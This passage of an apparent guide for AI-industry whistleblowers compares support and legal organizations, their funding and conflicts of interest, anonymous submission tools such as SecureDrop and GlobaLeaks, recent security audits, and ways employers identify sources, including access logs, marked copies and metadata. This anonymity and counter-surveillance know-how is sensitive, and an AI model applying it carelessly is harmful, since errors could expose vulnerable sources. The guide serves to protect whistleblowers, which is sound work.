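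AIWI recommends contacting one organization first, because every extra contact is another person who knows about the case. If that organization isn't a good fit, it can, with the insider's consent, refer her to another. In urgent cases, AIWI says an insider may want to approach several at once and should tell each of them that she is doing so.

### Legal representation

Psst, Whistleblower Aid and the Government Accountability Project all have lawyers who can advise or represent an insider, but they have different strengths.

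Three women who had worked with whistleblowers founded Psst in September 2024. Columbia Journalism Review's *Whisper Networking* (2025) reports that two of them, the lawyer Jennifer Gibson and the former journalist Rebecca Petras, came from The Signals Network. The third, Amber Scorah, had run Lioness, which helped people publish their accounts of wrongdoing. Gibson described three Meta whistleblowers who each knew part of a story about how the company moderated posts on the war in Gaza. Each was working with a different journalist or civil society group, and the story never came out. Psst's encrypted Safe is meant to prevent this by matching similar reports.

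Gibson is licensed to practice in California, according to Psst's *About Us* page, and the staff attorney, Kristin Brown, is licensed in New York and Washington, DC. Gibson works from the UK, so a Californian insider may also need a local lawyer if her case goes to court.

Psst's best-known AI case concerns what a company did with its technology, not model safety. According to AIWI's *Psst*, the team helped Holly Alpine, a former Microsoft employee, expose contracts to supply AI that would help oil companies extract more fossil fuel. Psst says it has significant experience with practices that may be legal but the public should know about. That experience would suit the attendee if her company's omission turned out to be legal.

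John Tye, a former State Department official who had raised concerns about government surveillance, founded Whistleblower Aid in 2017. Its clients have included Frances Haugen, who disclosed internal documents about the harms of Facebook's products, and Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security. AIWI estimates that about half of Whistleblower Aid's cases are in tech. According to the organization's team page, its director, Libby Liu, created the Open Technology Fund, which supports tools against censorship and surveillance. That background is useful to insiders who worry about how their employers might trace them.

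The Government Accountability Project is much older and has defended more than 8,000 whistleblowers. The group doesn't focus on tech or AI, according to AIWI's *Government Accountability Project*, but its lawyers know retaliation law well. Impala, a database of nonprofits, describes a brief the group filed in the US Supreme Court for Senators Chuck Grassley and Ron Wyden. The case concerned how much a corporate whistleblower has to prove, and the court sided with the whistleblower in 2024.

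The Government Accountability Project represents clients for free while they are unemployed and have no resources. If a retaliation claim goes to court, it asks clients to contribute what they can afford toward the costs, and they can usually recover that money if they win or settle. A well-paid engineer who still has her job might therefore have to pay something. The group also refuses documents with a first application, which would keep applicants from sending confidential files before a lawyer has advised them.

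None of the clients that AIWI names in its profiles of these organizations worked on frontier models. Kokotajlo and his colleagues at OpenAI went to Lawrence Lessig instead. The organizations may well have confidential clients at the leading developers, but an insider can't tell from the public record how well they would handle a dispute about a biological weapons test. She could ask which technical experts they would bring in.

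### Grants, media help and personal support

The Signals Network offers the widest range of practical help. Its fund can pay for lawyers, living expenses for a limited time, temporary relocation, security, counseling, career support and publicity, according to AIWI's *The Signals Network Whistleblower Protection Fund (WPF)*. The application takes one or two days, and dozens of people receive money each year. The organization considers applicants' assets, which could count against an engineer with valuable shares even if she can't sell them.

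An insider can contact The Signals Network anonymously and without a lawyer, though she needs one for the formal application. The organization asks for a short timeline, the kind of help she needs and her goals, with no attachments. About a third of its roughly 40 cases in a recent year were in tech. Tyler Shultz, who helped expose the blood-testing company Theranos, sits on its board.

Psst also has what AIWI calls a small defense fund, which can pay for legal costs, living expenses and counseling. Psst's own staff handle media work and security. AIWI offers a digital privacy guide and, in a few cases, specially secured devices.

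Counseling matters because most whistleblowers suffer severe anxiety, depression or other mental health problems, according to Dutch research cited by Jones (2025) in *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight*. They can also struggle to pay ordinary bills. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *In Wake of MIT Epstein News, Whistleblower Aid Sees Uptick in Informants* reports that Whistleblower Aid paid a client's rent for several months after his employer fired him for speaking out.

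LASST's AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund covers only legal expenses. According to AIWI, these can include advice before a disclosure, retaliation claims, responses to subpoenas and technical consultants who help a lawyer. Whistleblowers don't have to show financial need. Journalists and relatives who have legal costs from helping a whistleblower can also apply, but the fund considers their finances. Tyler Whitmer, a commercial litigator with more than 15 years' experience, founded LASST in 2024.

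It is unclear whether the fund is still open. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund* marked it inactive in April 2026, but AIWI still listed it in July with full instructions for applicants. LASST's profile on a donation website describes its court briefs, research and public campaigns, but not the fund. LASST's *Lawyer* (2026), a job advertisement from January, mentions legal advice to "like-minded organizations and individuals" but doesn't mention the fund either.

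This uncertainty could be expensive, because LASST prefers to reimburse costs after applicants have incurred them. An insider who hired a lawyer relying on AIWI's listing could have to pay the whole bill, so she should get a written commitment first. The Signals Network prefers to fund future costs, which is safer for someone without savings.

### What speaking up costs

Some insiders pay nothing, since a person who reports anonymously, is never identified and keeps her job may need only a few hours of free legal advice. Costs rise steeply when an employer retaliates. AIWI puts legal fees in retaliation cases at $20,000 to $200,000, and says whistleblowers' incomes are on average 7–10% lower each year afterwards.

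The lost income can matter more than the legal fees. An Anthropic engineer on the median pay of $557,000 who lost 7–10% of it would lose $39,000 to $56,000 a year, or roughly $195,000 to $280,000 over five years. The percentages come from whistleblowers in general, so AI staff may do better or worse. Other employers want their skills, but only a few companies build frontier models, and those companies may be reluctant to hire an engineer who has fallen out with one of the others.

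An insider's shares can be worth far more than both. Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in equity, which AIWI puts at 85% of his family's net worth at the time. Lost equity is not among the costs that AIWI lists for the three defense funds.

AIWI also examined six named whistleblowers from AI and big tech companies. At least three had legal support, and the number may be higher because people don't always disclose it. Shane Jones, who warned that Microsoft's image generator could produce violent and sexual pictures, still works for Microsoft. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and received about £10,000 in compensation, but remains unemployed. AIWI chose these six cases from more than 70, and famous whistleblowers are probably unusual, so the cases aren't enough to establish what normally happens.

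### Contingency fees

A contingency lawyer charges nothing upfront and takes a share of the money if the client wins. Whistleblowers can win money mainly by suing an employer for retaliation or by claiming an award from a government program that pays for information about certain offenses.

The two best-known award programs cover fraud on investors and fraud on the government. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Courts can also order the losing company to pay the whistleblower's legal fees.

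AIWI tells insiders that contingency lawyers receive 15–30% of the government's recovery. This appears to be a mistake, because 15–30% is the whistleblower's share under the False Claims Act, and the lawyer takes a percentage of that share. If the government recovers $10 million and the whistleblower's share is 20%, her award is $2 million. A lawyer with a 40% contingency fee would receive $800,000 of it, and she would keep $1.2 million. Under AIWI's description, the lawyer would receive between $1.5 million and $3 million.

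Most awards are much smaller. AIWI puts the average award for False Claims Act whistleblowers at about $140,000, which is about three months' pay for the engineer earning $557,000. Even before her lawyer takes a share, that would be poor compensation for losing her career.

Contingency fees let people without savings hire good lawyers, and they give those lawyers a reason to turn down weak cases. But they steer lawyers toward claims that can produce money. If the attendee's company had misled shareholders about the missing test result, a contingency lawyer might see a promising SEC case. If the company had sold the model to the military and lied about the result, he might see an even better case under the False Claims Act. He would have much less reason to take a case about a danger that had cost investors and the government nothing. California's SB 53 lets the Attorney General seek a penalty,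 but it doesn't offer the whistleblower a share.

New technology makes the problem worse because it is often unclear which practices are illegal. LawAI gives the example of Napster, a music-sharing service that started in 1999. By the time the courts had settled whether its practices were legal, new sites were using slightly different technology. A lawyer who works for a share of the winnings can't easily predict how a court will treat a practice that no court has considered.

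The lawyer may therefore present a safety concern as a financial one. He could describe a hidden biological weapons test mainly as a risk to the share price and send the report only to the SEC, which can do little about the danger. The attendee could ask him to send the facts to the Attorney General too. She could also take the case to a nonprofit whose lawyers earn a salary whether or not the case brings in money.

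High pay in the AI industry makes it easier to find a contingency lawyer once a company has retaliated. A fired engineer could claim far more in lost wages and shares than most employees could, so a lawyer might take her case even if the danger she reported broke no law, provided a law protected her report. Before she is fired, she has nothing to claim, although this is when she most needs advice.

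Nonprofits can have some of the same incentive. Whistleblower Aid takes a small share of SEC awards, and some lawyers in Psst's network work on contingency. An insider can ask whether her lawyer would earn more if she chose one recipient over another.

### Where the money comes from

These organizations depend on donations, and the known sums are small. In a funding appeal on Manifund, a platform for charitable projects, Psst reported a grant of $400,000 from the "Silicon Valley Community Fund" and $16,000 from individuals. One retaliation case that cost $200,000 to defend would have used almost half of that.

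The grant probably came from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a large charity that manages money for many donors. Wealthy people can open accounts there and recommend grants without being publicly named, so the original donor may be unknown. Psst also declined to tell Columbia Journalism Review who its individual donors were, but they gave only $16,000, less than 4% of the total. The person behind the large grant, if there was one, would matter more. Jones later reported that the money came from "a private tech foundation" and individuals. The foundation's contribution might be the same grant or a new one.

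AIWI and LASST share a known funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* recommended $251,000 for AIWI and $150,000 for LASST. The money was to come from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who gives heavily to work on AI risk. LASST had to raise money from other donors to claim $50,000 of its share. The fund warned that some of its recommendations might never become grants.

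LASST's $150,000 would have paid one lawyer the lowest salary in the range it advertised in January 2026. AIWI's *Support Us* says the organization relies entirely on donations, including cryptocurrency, but does not name the donors.

Some people also work unpaid or bring their own funding. By 2019, Tye had worked unpaid at Whistleblower Aid for more than two years. Psst asks its year-long legal fellows to find a university, law firm or other institution to support them. Fellows help with individual cases, so if a law firm funds one, Psst would need to check whether the firm also represents an AI developer. The same conflict of interest can prevent lawyers at large firms from taking an insider's case for free.

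### Whether funders influence which cases get help

Tallinn has strong views on AI risk and a stake in Anthropic, whose first major funding round he led in 2021. The organizations he supports might therefore favor cases about catastrophic danger or be reluctant to help someone with a complaint about Anthropic.

The influence of Tallinn's views is easier to see, because LASST is open about its priorities. Its fund favors cases about the safety of frontier AI systems, and LASST as a whole focuses on catastrophic risks from AI and biotechnology. A contractor who wanted to report that a developer had underpaid its data labelers would probably have to go elsewhere. But nothing suggests that Tallinn pushed LASST toward these priorities. It is just as likely that he supported LASST because it already shared his concerns.

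There is less evidence that his investment matters. The grants he recommended were for general support, so he wasn't choosing which insiders to help. AIWI has also criticized Anthropic, along with other companies. *Call on AI companies* complained that five of the six companies it targeted did not publish their whistleblowing policies. Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, said at the time that OpenAI was the only AI company that had published any version of its policy.

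AIWI's collection of 16 anonymous disclosures might look more suspicious, but other explanations fit it as well as bias does. OpenAI accounts for six of the disclosures and xAI for five. In the Anthropic case that AIWI highlights, the Pentagon was pressing the company to remove restrictions on military use, and the company was not the one accused of wrongdoing. However, AIWI compiled the collection from news reports and did not represent the people who made the disclosures. Staff at OpenAI and xAI may have had more to complain about or better contacts with reporters.

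Whistleblower Aid has taken a case that could have upset donors. In 2019 it represented Signe Swenson, a former fundraiser at the MIT Media Lab who revealed how the lab had concealed its ties to Jeffrey Epstein. Tye told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he didn't know whether the case would help or hurt his own fundraising. This one case doesn't rule out donor pressure at Whistleblower Aid or at other organizations.

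It would be more useful to know how many insiders from each developer asked for help and how many each organization turned away. AIWI says the three defense funds can accept or reject any case at their discretion. But publishing these figures could put clients at risk. If an organization revealed that two people from a particular company had asked for help, the company might start looking for them.

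Another concern is that Labenz, one of six people who evaluated applications in the grant round's main track, has donated to AIWI, volunteered for it and helped it raise money. That track accounted for $197,000 of the $251,000 recommended for AIWI. Labenz disclosed his ties on his podcast, but the published recommendations show only totals for each track, so outsiders can't tell how much his opinion counted or whether he stepped aside. His ties make the grant weaker evidence that independent judges think AIWI does good work, though they don't mean that AIWI gives insiders bad advice.

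The same grant round also included recommended grants to other people and groups an insider might meet: $548,000 for METR, $371,000 for AI Lab Watch, whose founder has offered confidential calls to AI staff, and $783,000 for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. An insider could consult AIWI, get a grant from LASST, speak to an evaluator at METR and give an interview to a reporter Tarbell supports, and Tallinn's money might have helped pay for all four. If he changed his priorities, several of these organizations could lose funding at once.

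More donors would reduce that risk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says its matching pledges are partly meant to make the groups it supports more independent. An insider at Anthropic who is uneasy about Tallinn's role could start with the Government Accountability Project, which was defending whistleblowers decades before Anthropic was founded. She could also ask any organization whether its major donors own shares in her employer.

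### Whether campaigners can give neutral advice

Several of these organizations also campaign. LASST helped organize a coalition against OpenAI's original restructuring plan and helped write a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. It also revealed that Musk's own AI company, xAI, had stopped being a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must consider the public interest. AIWI campaigns for stronger whistleblower protections in US and EU law, according to The Cognitive Revolution.

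Whistleblower groups have also taken positions on AI regulation. In December 2025, Transparency International U.S. (2025) published a coalition letter opposing any federal measure to override state AI laws. The coalition supported Grassley's bill but argued that protecting whistleblowers would achieve little without meaningful AI laws. A developer could reasonably say that groups like these want insiders to provide evidence for their cause.

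The organizations have several replies. Whistleblower Aid's *We rely on your donations* describes its legal advice as "never ideological or partisan". It also tells potential clients not to donate, which helps keep case decisions separate from fundraising. AIWI promises not to act without an insider's consent and says that support organizations never require anyone to disclose anything. Some of the campaigning would also help developers handle problems privately. For example, AIWI asks companies to publish their whistleblowing policies so that internal channels work better.

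US professional rules also require lawyers to protect their independent judgment when someone else pays them. If the attendee becomes Gibson's client and silence is best for her, Gibson has to advise it, however useful her story might be to Psst. But those rules don't apply in the same way to storytellers or campaigners at the same organization, and they don't oblige an organization to accept a case.

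A support organization's campaigning can also put an insider's identity at risk. AIWI notes that OpenAI has subpoenaed nonprofit critics. An organization that opposes a developer in public or in court is more likely to receive a subpoena, and its files may include insiders' messages to staff who aren't lawyers. An insider could reduce this risk by speaking only to the organization's lawyers and asking where they keep their records.

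A conflict is most likely when a client wants to settle. Suppose the developer fires the attendee and later offers her $1 million if she drops her retaliation claim and stops talking to the press. The deal would still let her speak to regulators, and she wants to accept it. Her lawyer has to respect that decision. An organization that has spent a year preparing a public case might be disappointed, and so might its donors. Before she takes a grant, she should ask whether she would have to repay it, or lose further support, if she settled.

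## How anonymous submission tools work

An insider may want to contact a newspaper, a regulator or a support organization without giving their name. A submission tool is software that carries their message to the recipient. It can hide the content of the message, the fact that the insider sent one, and the link between the message and the insider. Encryption hides the content by scrambling the text so that only someone with the right key can read it, but it doesn't hide the other two.

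Suppose she encrypts an email about the missing test result and sends it to a reporter from her work laptop. Her employer can't read it, but the company's records may show that she wrote to a newspaper, and when. If a story appears a month later, the company can suspect her without reading the email. By contrast, anyone can read an unsigned postcard, but few people could work out who sent it.

### From a café to a newsroom

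SecureDrop, an open-source tool that the nonprofit Freedom of the Press Foundation maintains, is designed to protect all three. More than 60 major newsrooms use it, according to the Tor Project.

SecureDrop's developers advise sources to use their own computer on public Wi-Fi, and never to use a phone, a tablet, or a workplace computer or network. They also direct sources to instructions that open only in the free Tor Browser, because an internet provider may keep a record of anyone who reads the ordinary help pages.

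Tor Browser sends her message through a chain of relays, which are computers run by volunteers around the world. It wraps the message in layers of encryption, and each relay removes one. Tor was originally called The Onion Router because of these layers (The Intercept, 2015). The operator of the first relay can see her network address but not which site she is visiting, and operators further along can see only the relays on either side of theirs. A SecureDrop site has an address ending in .onion, which people can reach only through Tor. The newsroom's server builds its own chain of relays, which meets hers in the middle. The café can tell that somebody is using Tor, and the newsroom can tell that somebody has sent a message, but neither can link that Tor user to that message.

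The newsroom has a pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key can decrypt it. When a source's message arrives, the server encrypts it with the public key and stores the result. *Designing the next generation of SecureDrop* (Myers, 2025) explains that a journalist then downloads the encrypted file over Tor and carries it to a second computer, which holds the private key and never connects to the internet. Malware in a document therefore can't send anything out, not even a signal that a journalist has opened the file.

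The message is most exposed on the server, because an intruder who controlled it could read and copy the message before it was encrypted. SecureDrop's *Threat Model*, which its developers wrote for an early version, warns that readable text may stay in the server's memory for up to 24 hours. End-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and the recipient can read the message, would solve this. But the source's browser would have to encrypt the message with JavaScript, the code that websites run on visitors' computers, and SecureDrop asks sources to turn JavaScript off for safety.

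Myers says that a visit leaves no trace on the source's computer. But the *Threat Model* says that a forensic examination could show that she had used Tor Browser, and could show which sites she had visited only if someone seized the computer while she was submitting.

### Coming back for questions

SecureDrop, like the EU AI Office's inbox, lets the recipient question an anonymous source. It gives the source a receipt code that serves as both username and password. The source can later log in with the code to read the journalist's questions and answer them.

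The code has to be hard to guess. SecureDrop picks seven random words from a list of about 7,000, which gives 7,000⁷, or roughly 8 × 10²⁶, possible codes. GlobaLeaks, the tool behind Third Opinion, issues a 16-digit number, which gives only 10¹⁶. But GlobaLeaks' *Application security* points out that a source can hide this number more easily because it looks like a phone number.

GlobaLeaks compensates for the smaller number of codes by making each guess slow and having codes expire. Each attempt to unlock a source's key takes about a second and 128 megabytes of memory, according to GlobaLeaks' *Encryption protocol*. At that speed, one computer would need more than 300 million years to try every code, and a million computers would need about 300 years.

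Someone is more likely to steal the attendee's SecureDrop code than to guess it. Anyone who finds the code can read the replies she hasn't deleted and write to the journalist posing as her. SecureDrop's developers suggest that she memorize the code and then destroy any written copy. If she forgets it, the newsroom can't send her a new one.

### Hiding the fact that she wrote

Millions of people use popular messaging apps, so one more encrypted message attracts no attention, but a newspaper's SecureDrop may get only one or two users a day. Myers explains that anyone who could watch the server's storage might learn that the newspaper had a new source just by seeing a new encrypted file. If the file appeared an hour after an employee left a tense meeting, her company might be able to identify her from the timing without reading it.

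The Guardian's news app regularly sends decoy messages to the newspaper, so that an observer can't tell when a reader sends a real one. The University of Cambridge, whose researchers developed the underlying technology, says this gives whistleblowers plausible deniability.

SecureDrop's developers are working on a different method for replies. In the design Myers describes, everyone who checks for messages receives the same number of encrypted clues, for example 500. Someone with a reply waiting can open one of the clues and use it to fetch the reply, while someone without one can't open any. The server creates new clues for every request, so a stranger can't count the messages by checking every day.

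*The SecureDrop Protocol* (Berra, Linker and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a full version of this system with end-to-end encryption. According to the paper, the Freedom of the Press Foundation plans to begin integrating it in 2026. Until newsrooms have it, sources depend on the server being secure.

### Who runs each tool and what a court could get

A tool's operator is whoever runs its server, and may not be the recipient. Besides SecureDrop and GlobaLeaks, the table covers Hush Line, a tip line that the nonprofit Science & Design runs for journalists, lawyers and others; Signal, an encrypted messaging app; and commercial hotline platforms, which vendors sell to employers.

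| Tool | Who runs the server | Who holds the keys | What the operator can see | What a court could obtain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureDrop | The newsroom, on its own premises | The newsroom, on an offline computer | The text, but not the source's network address | Stored messages, the time of each source's latest message, and anything the newsroom has decrypted |
| GlobaLeaks | The recipient organization or a hosting company | The server stores them, locked with recipients' passwords and sources' codes | Text as it arrives, and the network address of anyone who doesn't use Tor | Encrypted reports from the operator, readable ones from a recipient |
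| Hush Line | Science & Design, or an organization that runs its own copy | The recipient | Which account receives a message, and the text if the sender's browser didn't encrypt it | Encrypted messages from the operator, readable ones from the recipient |
| Signal | The nonprofit behind the app | The two users' devices | Phone numbers and basic account data, but no text | Account dates from Signal, and the conversation from either phone |
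| Commercial hotline | Usually the vendor | Depends on the product | Depends on the product | Whatever the vendor or employer has kept |

SecureDrop's developers designed the software not to record sources' network addresses or browser details, so that there are no such records for a court to demand. They also require newsrooms to keep the servers on their own premises, so that a legal order has to go to the newsroom, which can fight it. A third party running the server could receive an order without the newsroom ever knowing. The same risk applies to an organization that uses Hush Line's hosted service or pays someone else to host GlobaLeaks.

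AIWI avoids this by running its own copy of GlobaLeaks on dedicated servers in Germany. But GlobaLeaks has an optional setting that gives administrators a master key to every report, so that evidence isn't lost if someone forgets a password. Its developers recommend the setting unless only the recipients should have access. They also advise organizations to explain their choice in their privacy policies, where sources can look for it.

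Hush Line tries to encrypt a message before it leaves the sender's browser. Science & Design's *Hush Line* describes a fallback that encrypts the message on the server. The fallback presumably matters most to careful users, because Tor Browser's "Safest" setting turns off the JavaScript that encryption in the browser normally needs. The recipient can reply to the source, but the source would have to send a new message to answer a question. Psst built its Safe on Hush Line.

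Signal gives the best protection for a message's content but does much less to hide who sent it, so it suits people who want confidentiality more than people who want anonymity. Its published replies to US subpoenas have contained little more than the dates an account was created and last connected. But the attendee needs a phone number to register, and the conversation stays on both phones unless someone deletes it. She can hide her number from the reporter, but Privacy Guides warns in its *Hush Line review* (2026) that an account remains tied to its owner's identity unless she takes extensive precautions. Psst gives out a Signal number for urgent support, according to GIJN's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*.

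The Freedom of the Press Foundation tried building Signal's encryption into SecureDrop, but the two designs conflict. Signal has to store constantly changing keys on the user's device, while SecureDrop is supposed to leave nothing there.

Commercial hotlines are hard to generalize about because vendors make different technical choices and the employer is the customer. OpenAI's promise that it can't access identifying metadata is useful, but if an outside vendor hosts a line like this, staff also need to know what the vendor records and how long it keeps it. Anonymous reports may also get less attention. GlobaLeaks' *Threat model* advises companies to treat unsigned submissions as tip-offs that recipients may follow up, rather than as formal reports that require follow-up.

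### What recent audits found

In June 2026, the security firm ISGroup tested whether someone with ordinary access to commercial AI models could find weaknesses in GlobaLeaks. *What Can an Attacker Find With an LLM?* (Ongaro and Fiorillo, 2026) reports 29 confirmed vulnerabilities and another 12 ways to slow or block the service. The models cost about $3,140, or $77 per finding, not including pay for the experts who checked each one.

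None of the flaws broke the encryption. The two most serious affected the accounts of recipients, the people who handle reports. One let anyone with access to a recipient's open session, for example on a borrowed laptop, change the password and keep the account. The other let users back in after an administrator had disabled their accounts. A less severe flaw let a single malicious submission lock existing sources out of their reports, which would have made their receipt codes useless.

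GlobaLeaks (2026) says it fixed all the confirmed vulnerabilities, starting with version 5.0.96 on 24 June. ISGroup did not check the fixes, which protect only organizations that install the update. AIWI says it runs the latest version, but a source can't assume that every organization does.

The low cost is a particular concern for AI insiders. ISGroup used models that anyone can pay for, while a frontier developer may have stronger ones that it hasn't released. Breaking into a whistleblowing platform would be a crime, and there is no sign that any developer has tried. But a foreign intelligence service could easily afford the same search.

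SecureDrop had a smaller audit in 2026. The Freedom of the Press Foundation hired the firm X41 D-Sec to examine a new application for reading submissions. The firm initially reported one medium-severity issue and three low-severity ones. The medium issue could let an attacker who had already taken over one isolated part of a journalist's computer read the journalist's replies. The foundation plans to address it in a future version. ISGroup examined all of GlobaLeaks' public code, while X41 D-Sec concentrated on one application, so the number of issues found in each audit doesn't show that SecureDrop is safer than GlobaLeaks.

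The Open Technology Fund (2024) published an audit of Hush Line that included a simple version with no user accounts or database. The hosted service now has both, so that part of the audit is a poor guide to the service's security.

### Tor-only forms and ordinary web forms

AIWI accepts Third Opinion questions only through Tor. It argues that the subject is sensitive enough to justify this precaution and that Tor Browser makes it easy. Someone who has never used Tor may not find it easy, especially if she is frightened and has only ten minutes. The people put off by a Tor-only form are hard to count because they leave no record.

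A web form that works in any browser is easier to use than one that requires Tor Browser, but the operator could record the source's network address, and the source's internet provider could record the visit to the site. GlobaLeaks calls this kind of access "confidential" and reserves "anonymous" for people who use Tor Browser. These labels describe the connection, so a source with a "confidential" connection may still be anonymous to the recipient.

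How much the difference matters depends on who might investigate. If the attendee fills in a web form at home on her own laptop, her employer can't normally see her internet provider's records, though it might seek them in a lawsuit. A government agency could get them more easily. If she uses the office network, her employer may learn about the visit that day.

The best argument for web forms is that people who give up on Tor may do something less safe. According to the Harvard technologist Latanya Sweeney, quoted by GIJN, Frances Haugen photographed Facebook documents and uploaded them to Google Drive for a reporter, which meant trusting Google. A web form with good encryption would have involved fewer outsiders.

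Recipients face a similar choice. SecureDrop's hardware costs $2,200 to $2,400, and its developers suggest allowing at least a week for setup and testing, plus time to train staff. A large newspaper can manage this more easily than a nonprofit with five employees. Offering both a Tor address and a web form seems a sensible compromise for most organizations, as long as sources see an explanation of the web form's risk before they type anything. GlobaLeaks supports both options, shows users which kind of connection they have, and lets administrators require Tor.

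### Fake channels

In 2019, someone built a fake copy of The Guardian's SecureDrop page. IT Security Guru (2019) reports that it tried to collect sources' receipt codes and promoted an Android app that gave attackers access to the victim's phone. SecureDrop's encryption does not protect against a fake page, and the *Threat Model* assumes that the source has reached the real site.

A source can make several checks:

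- She can open the organization's main website in Tor Browser and copy the .onion address from there, instead of following a link in an email or advertisement. A fake site can look identical, but it can't use the real site's address without stealing its private key.
- She can compare the address with the SecureDrop Directory, as SecureDrop's *Before You Submit* recommends. The directory is incomplete, so a missing entry doesn't prove that a site is fake.
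- On Hush Line, she can check whether Science & Design has verified the account.
- She can distrust anyone who contacts her first. AIWI says its staff will never email an insider out of the blue to ask for sensitive information, and that she can check the digital signature on any message that claims to come from them.

These checks work less well against a new organization that is a front. A company or an intelligence service could install genuine GlobaLeaks software, give the site a reassuring name and receive every report over an encrypted connection. The address would also be correct. The attendee would need to find out who runs the organization, preferably from a group she already trusts, before telling it anything about the test.

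An impostor could also work from inside a real channel. Until the 2026 fixes, GlobaLeaks identified recipients by display names, which recipients could change themselves. If a site let the attendee choose who would read her report, a dishonest recipient could have posed as a colleague she trusted.

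## How an anonymous source can still be identified

Even if the attendee finds the genuine site, sends her report from a café and leaves nothing on any server that points to her, the company may still work out who she is. A submission tool can hide where a message came from, but the recipient has to be able to read the message, and its contents may identify her.

The size of the anonymity set, the group of people who could each be the source, depends on what the observer knows. A newspaper reader might think any of the developer's 2,000 staff wrote the report. The company's security team can check who opened the test result and who attended the meeting, and narrow the group to eight people. A source can therefore be anonymous to the recipient without being anonymous to her employer. The Intercept (2017) said it received a secret government document "completely anonymously" and did not know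 who had sent it. By the time its story came out, the FBI had questioned Reality Winner, and she had confessed to sending the document.

### From 2,000 people to one

Every detail in a report rules out the people it doesn't fit. In the invented case, the quoted result cuts the set from 2,000 people to 40, and the meeting cuts it to eight. One more detail can identify the source. If the attendee writes that she reread the test log on the evening of 12 March, and only one of the eight opened it that evening, the company can identify her. The phrase "as I said at the time" would also identify her if only one person had objected.

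Details that look harmless separately can identify a source when combined. Suppose the source is one of eight people, half of whom joined the company before 2024 and a quarter of whom trained as biologists. Mentioning only the first fact about the source leaves four people, and mentioning only the second leaves two. If the facts are unrelated, mentioning both leaves about one person (8 × ½ × ¼ = 1).

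*Silencing the Risk, Not the Whistle* (Staufer, Pallas and Berendt, 2024) uses an invented example from a paint company to show how a report's wording can identify its source. An employee reports that after "our group meeting" on a certain Tuesday, the head of the group poured a toxin into a sink. The word "our" narrows the source to the five people in the group. If only one of them stayed behind after the meeting, "after" identifies her. A much vaguer version, in which somebody poured a liquid into a "recepticle" somewhere in the company, could have come from anyone, but an investigator could not act on it. Even then, colleagues might recognize the misspelling.

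A German support organization told Staufer and colleagues that whistleblowers' accounts often include unnecessary personal details. The attendee could cut her job history without weakening her report. Deciding whether to cut the meeting is harder. If she reports only that a dangerous result exists and that the safety report omits it, any of forty people could have written her account, but the recipient would lose the evidence that the company omitted the result deliberately.

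### Access logs and work devices

Winner was a contractor at a US government agency. An FBI agent, Garrick (2017), in *Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrant*, described to a judge how investigators found her:

1. On 30 May 2017 the news outlet contacted the agency about its coming story and gave it a copy of the document.
2. The pages looked creased, which suggested that somebody had printed them and carried them out by hand.
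3. The agency checked its logs and found that six people had printed the document.
4. It searched those six people's desk computers. Only Winner's showed any email contact with the outlet.
5. On 3 June she admitted to the FBI that she had printed the document and mailed it.

The contractor's emails to the news outlet had no obvious connection to the leak. BuzzFeed News' *A Federal Government Contractor Has Been Charged With Leaking To The Intercept* describes them as a request for a podcast transcript and a confirmation. Many people email news outlets for ordinary reasons, but of the six people who had printed the document, only she had emailed the outlet.

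If the attendee opened the test result as part of her normal work, she is one of forty people in the log. If she opens it again a week later, prints it or downloads the whole folder, she stands out. For an insider, the added risk of going back for better evidence may therefore outweigh the value of that evidence.

Software can speed up this kind of search. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* summarizes a report in The Information, based on one unnamed source, that OpenAI's security team gives news articles to an internal chatbot that can search company documents, Slack and employees' email. The chatbot finds files or channels that contain the published information and lists who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, says employers' new AI and surveillance systems have raised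 the stakes for potential leakers.

Network records can expose someone even if nobody on the network can read her messages. In December 2013 a Harvard student, Eldo Kim, emailed hoax bomb threats to the university through Tor. According to an FBI affidavit, Harvard's records showed that he had used Tor on the campus wireless network in the hours before the emails arrived. He confessed when an agent questioned him.

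AIWI suggests that insiders connect through a public network somewhere they don't regularly go and use Tails, an operating system that runs from a USB stick and is designed to leave no trace on the computer. It says it can't guarantee anyone's anonymity, because many of the risks are on the insider's side.

### Marked copies and hidden data

A company can give each reader a slightly different copy of a document and wait to see which one leaks. The copies might differ in a comma, a synonym or the last digit of a number. Each place where the text can take one of two forms doubles the number of possible versions, so three such places are enough to tell eight readers apart, and eleven are enough for 2,000.

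Elon Musk wrote on Twitter in 2022 that Tesla had caught a leaker by sending everyone what looked like the same email, but with a different pattern of single and double spaces between sentences in each copy. Retyping the email would have destroyed that pattern, but it wouldn't remove a changed word or number. An insider who suspects a document is marked is therefore safer describing it in her own words and rounding its figures.

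Files also carry metadata, which is information about the file itself, such as the name of the account that created it and the time of the last edit. In 2005, for example, the serial killer Dennis Rader sent a floppy disk to a television station in Wichita. Police recovered a deleted document from it, and the document's metadata contained the name Dennis and the name of his church. A report that the attendee types at home could contain her name too, because word processors often store the account holder's name in the file.

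Sending a description instead of a file avoids most of these problems, though it gives the recipient weaker evidence.

### Earlier complaints, timing and the recipient's questions

The energy company Halliburton identified Anthony Menendez, a director in its accounting department, as a source even though the SEC had kept his name secret. *Halliburton Company v. Administrative Review Board* (2014), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, describes how the company did so.

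Menendez criticized Halliburton's accounting in a memo to colleagues in July 2005, and in November he filed a confidential complaint with the SEC. On 4 February 2006 he emailed the same complaint to the board of directors, under his own name and from his work address. Four days later the SEC told Halliburton to preserve certain documents. The agency didn't say who had complained, but the company's top lawyer had seen the email to the board and guessed it was Menendez. The lawyer told managers that the SEC was looking into "the allegations of Mr. Menendez", and Menendez's boss forwarded the message to fifteen people in his group. Menendez's colleagues began to avoid him. He went on leave and resigned that October.

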